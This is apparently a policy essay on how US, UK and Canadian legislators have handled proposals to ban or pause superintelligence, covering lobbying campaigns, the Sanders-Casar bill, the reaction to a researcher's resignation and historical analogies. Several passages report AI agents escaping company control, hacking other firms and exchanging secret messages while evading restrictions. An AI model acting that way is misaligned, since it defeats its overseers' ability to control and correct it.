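
Legislators who want to follow their voters can be wrong about what those voters think. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates, in 2012 and 2014. They asked each politician what share of people in their district supported various policies, then compared the answers with estimates from a large national survey.

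Almost everywhere, politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were, and Republicans made the larger errors. On gun control the average error exceeded 20 percentage points. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one. Politicians could still tell a liberal district from a conservative one.

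Broockman and Skovron suspect that these errors come from who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the pattern has since changed. In testimony to a House panel, Neblo (2025) reported that 25 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. If contact shapes what politicians believe, their errors may now lean less to the right than they did in 2014.

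Aides make similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information tended to be further off. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their opinions, even when constituents did not. The study did not rely on what staff thought had influenced them, so it avoids much of the flattery problem, and it suggests that business groups may have more influence than staff admit to CMF. But staff with mistaken views may also seek out groups that agree with them.

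A ban could therefore seem more or less popular than it is, depending on who contacts the legislator. Neblo estimates that only about one adult in seven contacts Congress each year, so on a new subject a few hundred committed people could give a legislator a misleading picture of the district. Good local polling might correct that picture, as it seems to have done in New Mexico. However, the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by Adam Thal in which politicians overestimated their constituents' financial difficulties and did not change their opinions when he corrected them. The New Mexico polling may have had more effect because it concerned a specific proposal.

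### How AI becomes a party issue

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of state legislators about AI, conducted in December 2021 as a follow-up to the email experiment on stories and expert information. The survey went to 7,355 legislators, and 129 replied, or about 2 percent. They came from 44 states, not including California or Texas, and 65 percent were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. Those who replied are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

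About 65 percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans. A ban is among the most formal kinds of regulation, so concern about the risks probably didn't predict support for a ban well.

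Jacobson and colleagues also asked whom legislators should listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on AI's ethical and social effects, both parties on average ranked academics second of seven groups.

A study of AI laws in three states examined how party divisions begin. It looked at how supporters defined the problem, which policy tool they chose, who testified, and which existing policy area each bill fell into.

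- **Idaho, 2019.** A bill on software that predicts whether a defendant should be released before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to fix. The sponsor dropped the requirement and kept only a right to inspect how the software works, and the bill passed unanimously.
- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
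- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance associations against civil rights and consumer groups. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.
- **Colorado, 2022.** A bill to pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

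The last case is the closest to a technology ban, and it suggests that both parties can support a moratorium when the companies that would lose from it are poorly organised. The police, who would have lost access to new systems, were divided, and the state's association of police chiefs favoured a pause. In Idaho, companies that insure bail payments expected to lose business to the software, so their trade group helped the sponsor write the law.

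Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so their cases are less useful for explaining why bills fail. Many other things also changed in Colorado between the two votes. The cases end in 2022, before many voters had used a chatbot, and the researchers think the parties have since found it harder to agree as AI companies have learned to coordinate their lobbying.

### Briefing British parliamentarians about extinction

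ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has described its lobbying in unusual detail. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez and her colleagues briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. A typical MP has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so few offices had anyone who could study the subject.

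The briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and most came from unsolicited emails with repeated follow-ups. García Martínez learned not to open by saying that AI could cause human extinction, because listeners asked how and she lacked the standing to convince them. Instead, she showed them a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and then its signatories, who included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She said parliamentarians were often surprised that the people building the technology had signed.

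She then explained that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and so do not fully understand how they work. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. She also brought news articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 percent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Finally, she asked the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's own statement.

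Parliamentarians raised several objections. Some suspected company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that independent scientists had given the same warning, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian assumed a company's board would stop a dangerous project. Others thought governments that could not control social media would be unable to control AI. Many had seen nothing impressive from AI, including an aide who said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

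This pitch relies more on authority than on evidence the listener can check, roughly as Haas's theory predicts when politicians face a technical subject. But the experts it cites did not all want the same policy. For example, a company head can sign a statement about extinction risk and still oppose a ban.

About one in three of the parliamentarians signed. García Martínez treats this as better evidence than their compliments, because politicians are usually polite to visitors. There were 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses.

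The assessment also gives a conversion rate of about 48.5 percent, counting only politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings with one new person each would produce about 78 signatures. ControlAI held somewhat more than 160 meetings, but many of the signatures beyond those 78 probably came by email or from meetings with several people. The rise from one in three may reflect a better pitch, more alarming news about AI or a different way of counting.

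Neither rate measures how persuasive the briefings would be to a typical parliamentarian, because people who accept a meeting about AI risk are likely to be more open to the argument. ControlAI says it wrote to every British lawmaker, and the 125 signatories are about 9 percent of them. Still, ControlAI very likely caused most of these signatures, because people rarely sign a statement unless someone shows it to them, though it is less clear how many signatories changed their minds.

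The statement's wording matters too. Its signatories call superintelligent AI a threat to national and global security, but ask Britain only to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A member of the governing party could sign without opposing the government's stated policy, and no signatory had to support a ban.

### Debates, an amendment and work abroad

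The House of Lords has since held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, the kind of help to an ally that Hall and Deardorff describe. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

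Members had to put their names to a legal text, which is a stronger commitment than signing a statement. But the amendment would create a power to respond to an emergency and would not prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence.

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Witnesses included two people from ControlAI and the heads of other organisations that warn of extinction from AI. Hearings take more of legislators' time than a signature does, but they are still several steps from a bill. The claim that ControlAI caused the hearings comes from the campaign and its allies, and a committee might have studied AI anyway.

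American results are at an earlier stage. By May 2026 ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, so most of its meetings were with aides. It says it has also helped people send over 195,000 messages asking elected officials to prohibit superintelligence. If all of them went to Congress, each member would have received about 364, fewer than a typical office receives in a week. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centres, like the one Sanders has drafted, because it thinks they would not address the extinction risk.

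### Is the campaign unusually fast?

The assessment by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources. Both writers declare a potential conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and the assessment ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

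Several of the comparisons are of little use. One campaign collected pledges from voters, another collected them from local councillors, and a third counts membership of parliamentary groups over 40 years. Four campaigns asked MPs to support a particular position and have comparable figures for MPs alone.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
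|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | A statement on AI risk | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, from 2005 | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

On this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. Its total in the assessment looks better partly because it includes members of the Lords, who never face voters, and of the devolved legislatures. But the comparison is a hard one for ControlAI, because the other campaigns chosen for it were well known and relatively successful, and they worked on subjects that MPs already knew well. When ControlAI began its campaign, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American representative Ted Lieu, had signed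 a statement on extinction risk from AI.

The other campaigns also show that collecting signatures can leave a campaign far from getting a law passed. The Big Ask had about 200,000 people write to their MPs, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. At about the same point in its own campaign, ControlAI had an amendment that the Commons had not yet debated. ControlAI also briefs mostly backbenchers, while ministers control most of what Parliament passes. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

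Signatories may also behave differently when their party tells them to vote the other way. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for a referendum on the European Union. By May 2026, ControlAI's supporters had not faced a comparable test.

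## How legislatures have treated proposals to ban or pause advanced AI

By early December 2026, a proposal to ban superintelligence had become a numbered bill in the US Congress, but no committee appears to have held a hearing on it or scheduled a markup. In Britain and Canada, where ControlAI briefs parliamentarians, legislators have held debates and hearings on the subject but have not passed a ban.

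The American record is more informative because attention rose within days of a researcher's public warning in September 2026, without a disaster. Most of the proposals that legislators then promoted are dated, so we can check which ones existed before the warning.

### Calls for a pause before 2026

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Sen. Bernie Sanders' office quoted that line three years later in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The companies did not pause, and Congress did not take up the moratorium. A Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that May, and Senate leaders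 held closed forums with executives and researchers in the autumn of 2023. These sessions covered AI's risks in general, so they do not count as serious consideration of a pause.

The first major floor vote was on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which the Republican Congress spent key parts of 2025 debating, according to The Independent. The House put a ten-year version in a budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates how united senators were. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had promoted the provision, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Senators could also have different reasons for the same vote, such as protecting a state child safety law or fearing superintelligence. The vote left states free to act but restricted no AI system. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state rules that his administration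 considered too burdensome, Gizmodo reported.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Signatories ranged from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. In a poll the institute commissioned, 64 percent of Americans said superhuman AI should be developed only after it is proven safe, or never. Members of Congress unveiled a bill to match the statement eleven months after its publication.

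### Data centres

Opposition to data centres led to a bill sooner. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a moratorium on building new ones. According to Gizmodo, it would end only with laws that require government approval of AI systems before release, protect against higher electricity prices and climate damage, and include policies to prevent job losses. Sanders told reporters that AI had received "far too little serious discussion" in Washington (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Gizmodo thought the bill had little chance under Trump.

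Residents had been fighting individual data centre projects for some time. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Complaints about data centres, unlike warnings about extinction, concern the obvious local effects that congressional aides look for, such as noise, water use and electricity bills.

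In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a floor vote on a narrow bill about data centres but showed no interest in broader AI regulation. Members who want to restrict data centres may not want to restrict AI, and a company can train a new model in an existing data centre.

Democrats were writing AI bills by early summer, three months before the warning that many accounts treat as the starting point. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) attributed the bills to pressure from voters worried about their communities. Two days later, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party divided between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping regulation. A panel of House Democrats was considering what to take up if the party won the midterm elections.

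### A ban announced before the warning

Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, and noted that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gave the sponsors' reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. In the most striking case, made public in July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while working around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement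 also said that the three companies had each promised in some form to stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous, and accused them of doing little to honour those promises.

Other members responded to similar concerns with much milder proposals. On the day of the Sanders announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents.

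### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He warned on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and he gave up his shares in Anthropic to say so. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also complained of unsafe practices and of people underestimating what AI can do.

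Current Anthropic employees then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within a few years. These replies made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

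Members of Congress reacted almost at once. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, Axios, 2026) reported that by 11 September dozens of them, mostly Democrats but including a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a temporary select committee on AI. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until the House passed safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026).

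Few of these members asked for a ban. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also sponsored a bill to require a "kill switch" that lets people shut down a powerful AI system. Concern about extinction seems to have led most members to support whatever AI policy they already found acceptable.

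### What the Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit

The sponsors released their text on 23 September, and it later became Senate bill 5493. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence in two ways, as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and as a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' earlier summary used a lower threshold, covering any system that could match people across a broad range of tasks or be easily modified to do so.

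The separate pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly twice that total to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would therefore cover every leading model but exempt most smaller systems.

The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a federal charter. A president who opposed regulation would therefore have to set up the regulator to lift the pause. Congress could also prolong the pause, intentionally or not, by refusing to fund the department.

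The bill also has a less noticed provision that may matter more, a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The listed traits include the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, help design weapons of mass destruction, hack around restrictions, and automate or greatly speed up AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one such trait is enough to make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. If so, the bill would outlaw products that companies are selling now.

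Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill on principle, but this objection depends only on the bill's text. The text makes the bill much more costly for companies than its title suggests, because a ban on existing models would end much of their business, while a ban on a system nobody has built would cost them nothing this year. A supporter could reply that a useful ban has to apply to earlier systems because waiting until superintelligence exists would be too late, but then members can't support the bill as a precaution that affects only future systems.

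Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders's office likened the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to The Daily Wire. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of current development. Not every group worried about superintelligence supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for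 Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that his group preferred "a more measured approach".

### Executives who say they would slow down

Some company leaders had said for months that they would welcome a slower pace. In the winter before the bill, Elon Musk of xAI said he would slow down AI if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same about other countries. On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

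These statements fall well short of support for the bill. Casar said that some people in the industry opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei has since said that he would be open to a pause that was verifiable and "truly global", but that China was unlikely to take part. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes his alternative, in which democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies while slowing China through controls on chip exports, better security at AI companies and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

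A company gives up little by promising to stop if everyone else does when it expects someone to refuse. The promise may still be sincere, because a company that stopped alone would probably lose its position without stopping the technology. Either way, an executive can publicly ask for a slowdown and oppose the only bill that would require one. Legislators have better grounds for citing these executives as evidence of danger than as evidence that the industry accepts a ban.

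### Suspicion of the companies' motives

Many Republicans saw the warnings as a sales pitch or an attempt to shut out competitors. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that giant companies appeared to be "rent-seeking" by asking for regulation that would protect their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation wanted to avoid competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell.

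Some on the left were suspicious too. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slowdown might be how much money they were spending, and argued that the government could use existing laws.

This suspicion is reasonable for executives who ask for rules they could easily meet. It does not fit well with Coxon, who gave up his shares, or with the employees who endorsed a bill that could dissolve their employers. But a senator has to judge the warnings quickly and may not distinguish a company from its staff.

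At least one senior Democrat also had doubts. The legislator, a ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party on a committee), told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually make the people who bring them less credible. García Martínez had reached a similar conclusion in Britain, where she learned not to begin by talking about extinction. Because the American legislator spoke anonymously, public statements probably made Democrats look more convinced than they were. Ranking members often become chairs when their party takes control, so this legislator may soon decide whether a committee considers a ban.

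### Why no vote followed

Trump opposed restrictions outright. He called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would call the technology "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He said the country must be the first to build the technology, which Sanders and Casar wanted to ban, and that whoever won the race would win overall.

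Republican leaders in Congress were less dismissive but had no plan to act. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, but "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its lead over China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, expected no vote soon. Several senators said their party's weekly lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in depth.

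When Solender wrote, the House planned to meet on only four more days before the 3 November election, so a leader who wanted to avoid the subject of AI safeguards could keep the existing schedule. That would leave no recorded vote for opponents to use. Arnold's theory of inattentive voters predicts this behaviour. There is no sign that either chamber voted on AI safeguards before the election.

Members who wanted a law disagreed about what it should do. The bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make large developers publish safety plans but block state laws on AI development for three years. That provision put off some safety campaigners and Democrats. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, preferred his bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, which would have the Energy Department test advanced systems. Cruz said his committee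 was working hard on a possible AI markup but that he didn't know whether the parties could agree.

### The election, money and polls

Democrats won both chambers in November. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", but he had an interest in saying so, and his claim does not show that AI decided many races. Possible presidential candidates were already taking positions. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives wanted the ban to become a test for Democrats running for president.

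AI companies and their investors also fund political groups on different sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Neither group was campaigning for a ban, so a candidate who wanted one could expect opposition from Leading the Future and perhaps little help from Public First Action.

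Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, argued that technology executives fund politicians and then write the rules for themselves. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. Research on lobbying gives some reason to doubt a claim this strong, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that differences in money predicted outcomes poorly. But if Massie is right, the money would mostly work by keeping a ban from coming to a vote, and that effect would be hard to see in voting records.

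Polls showed wide public support for action on AI. In a Quinnipiac survey reported by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 53 percent were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

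These figures are weak evidence of support for a ban. "Guardrails" could mean voluntary guidelines, a kill switch or Senate bill 5493, so a legislator who votes only for published safety plans can claim to agree with the 91 percent. The surveys also don't measure how many people would choose a candidate based on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about superintelligence in its poll, but probably few respondents had considered the question before, and nobody told them about the possible downsides of a ban.

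### Plans for the new Congress

Wilkins's *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (2026) reported that Democrats began preparing AI legislation within days of winning a congressional majority. In December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party thought AI's rapid growth demanded action. All pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

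Several members want a committee that deals only with AI. Lieu privately proposed a select committee to House Democratic leaders, and most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support. Some members objected that it would take work from existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided by September. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat whom Newsweek describes as calling for an AI pause, wants a joint House-Senate committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. In November the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also argued for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), citing the danger of AI that automates AI research.

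A new committee could help a ban by giving its supporters a place to propose it, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. But it could also let other committees ignore the subject. The anonymous ranking member who doubted Coxon supported the idea because a select committee could "do that work for me". The committee's effect would depend largely on who led it and whether it could send bills to the floor, which many select committees cannot do. The atomic energy committee could, but it became one of nuclear power's strongest promoters.

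In the House, Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members with no power to advance a bill. Its founders want safeguards against the most serious risks, but Whitesides rejected "a false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. The caucus may therefore bring in Republicans who are worried about AI and direct them towards alternatives to a ban.

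Casar has meanwhile proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI still. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI". He later described a "skinny bill" on RSI as a priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans.

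The narrower ban could be harder to write than it sounds. According to Reason, the Sanders and Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Using AI for AI research can mean anything from an engineer fixing one line of code with it to a company letting it design and test a whole new model. A ban would need a line somewhere between them that an inspector could check. Companies would also have a strong reason to fight the ban, because it would restrict something they already do. Its main political advantage is that members could vote for it without creating a cabinet department or accepting a general pause.

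### How much did the warning change?

The Hindustan Times article *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) described dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals after years of limited action. Yet most of the main proposals predated Coxon's post or drew on earlier bills.

| Proposal | When it became public | Main sponsors | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
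| Test advanced AI at the Energy Department | 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Bill |
| Halt data centre construction | March 2026 | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Bill |
| Require a kill switch | By early September 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Bill |
| Voluntary guidelines for AI agents | 3 September | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Bill |
| Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Announced 3 September, text 23 September | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Bill |
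| Publish safety plans, block some state laws | By mid-September | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Bill |
| Innovation and accountability rules | Text unreleased in September | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Similar bill cleared committee in the last Congress |
| Ban self-improving AI | November | Casar (D) | Announcement |

Coxon's warning therefore cannot explain why Sanders and Casar proposed a ban. The summer's security incidents are a better explanation, because the two sponsors cited them five days before he resigned. His warning probably did draw the attention of members who had been less focused on the subject. They responded within three days, and some referred directly to the warning. In so short a time, neither public opinion nor the nearness of the election changed enough to account for the surge.

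But earlier insiders had given similar warnings with less effect on Congress. The News International names Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google scientist, and Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who both left OpenAI. It credits Coxon's letter with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support one bill. Members of both parties had already been sponsoring AI bills together, so this was less unusual than it sounds.

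Several things were different in 2026. Companies had admitted losing control of their systems, Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, and an election was eight weeks away. With only one case, we can't separate the effects of these conditions. The July incidents had been public for weeks without producing a comparable reaction, which suggests they were not enough on their own. Because of those incidents, the episode is also not a clean test of how legislators respond to a warning when no harm has occurred. Nobody had died, but AI systems had broken into real companies, and members could treat that as evidence for what Coxon said.

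The election may have affected how members acted on their concern more than whether they were concerned. Democrats could promise to act in 2027, blame Republicans for the delay and avoid choosing between rival bills. Republicans could wait for attention to fade. Democrats then won control, probably for reasons that had little to do with AI, which gave them the committee chairs from January. If a committee holds a hearing on a ban next year, the election will be part of the reason, though people may credit Coxon.

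By the end of September, Congress had two of Kingdon's three conditions, a recognised problem and a full text. It lacked the third, favourable politics, because the president and the leaders who controlled the schedule opposed a pause. The politics will be only partly better in January. A ban would still need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and at least eleven to override a veto in the Senate if all 100 senators voted. Those numbers assume that every Democrat supports a ban, which the anonymous ranking member's comments give reason to doubt.

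## How far the historical cases apply to an AI pause

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often appeal to history. In remarks that Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* reproduces, Representative Greg Casar proposed international agreements like those of the Cold War. Such appeals usually depend on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legislators took earlier bans seriously under certain conditions, such as expert warnings, an alarming event, a ready draft and weak opposition from users.
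2. Those conditions can exist for advanced AI.
3. Advocates of a pause should therefore try to create them.

History supports the first premise only weakly. Across the nine cases, weak opposition from users was the only condition that matched the outcomes well, and even that match could be chance. Campaigners created few of these conditions. Nobody cloned Dolly the sheep to make a case against cloning, and poison gas had lost most of its military value before the Senate agreed to give it up. DuPont is a partial exception, because the 1977 ozone law helped change its position.

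AI already meets several of the conditions. Prominent scientists have warned about it, companies have admitted losing control of their systems, and Congress has the full text of a bill. Weak opposition is the condition most clearly missing. Nobody sells superintelligence yet, so a ban on it alone might resemble the state bans on cultivated meat, which mostly came before any sales. But AI companies hope to profit from building superintelligence, and the Sanders and Casar bill would probably also cover today's models. The second premise is therefore more plausible for a ban that doesn't cover current products.

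Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would need more support. A factor that often precedes bans may not cause them, so producing more of it may not make a ban more likely. Advocates also have to show that a pause would do more good than harm, and that campaigning for one is a better use of their time than working on milder rules.

A comparison can still be useful when the technologies differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of this comparison point out that AI has many more uses than a nuclear weapon, is harder to detect, and involves private developers more. Hatz argues that we also learn something by understanding why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Understanding why a past technology ban would fail for AI is useful in the same way.

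### Many uses and no obvious substitute

CFCs come closest to AI in economic importance because they had many industrial uses. But Congress and the agencies could regulate one use at a time, starting with spray cans, which had cheap alternatives. A limit on training AI models would affect every use at once, because the same model can write software, tutor a student and look for security flaws.

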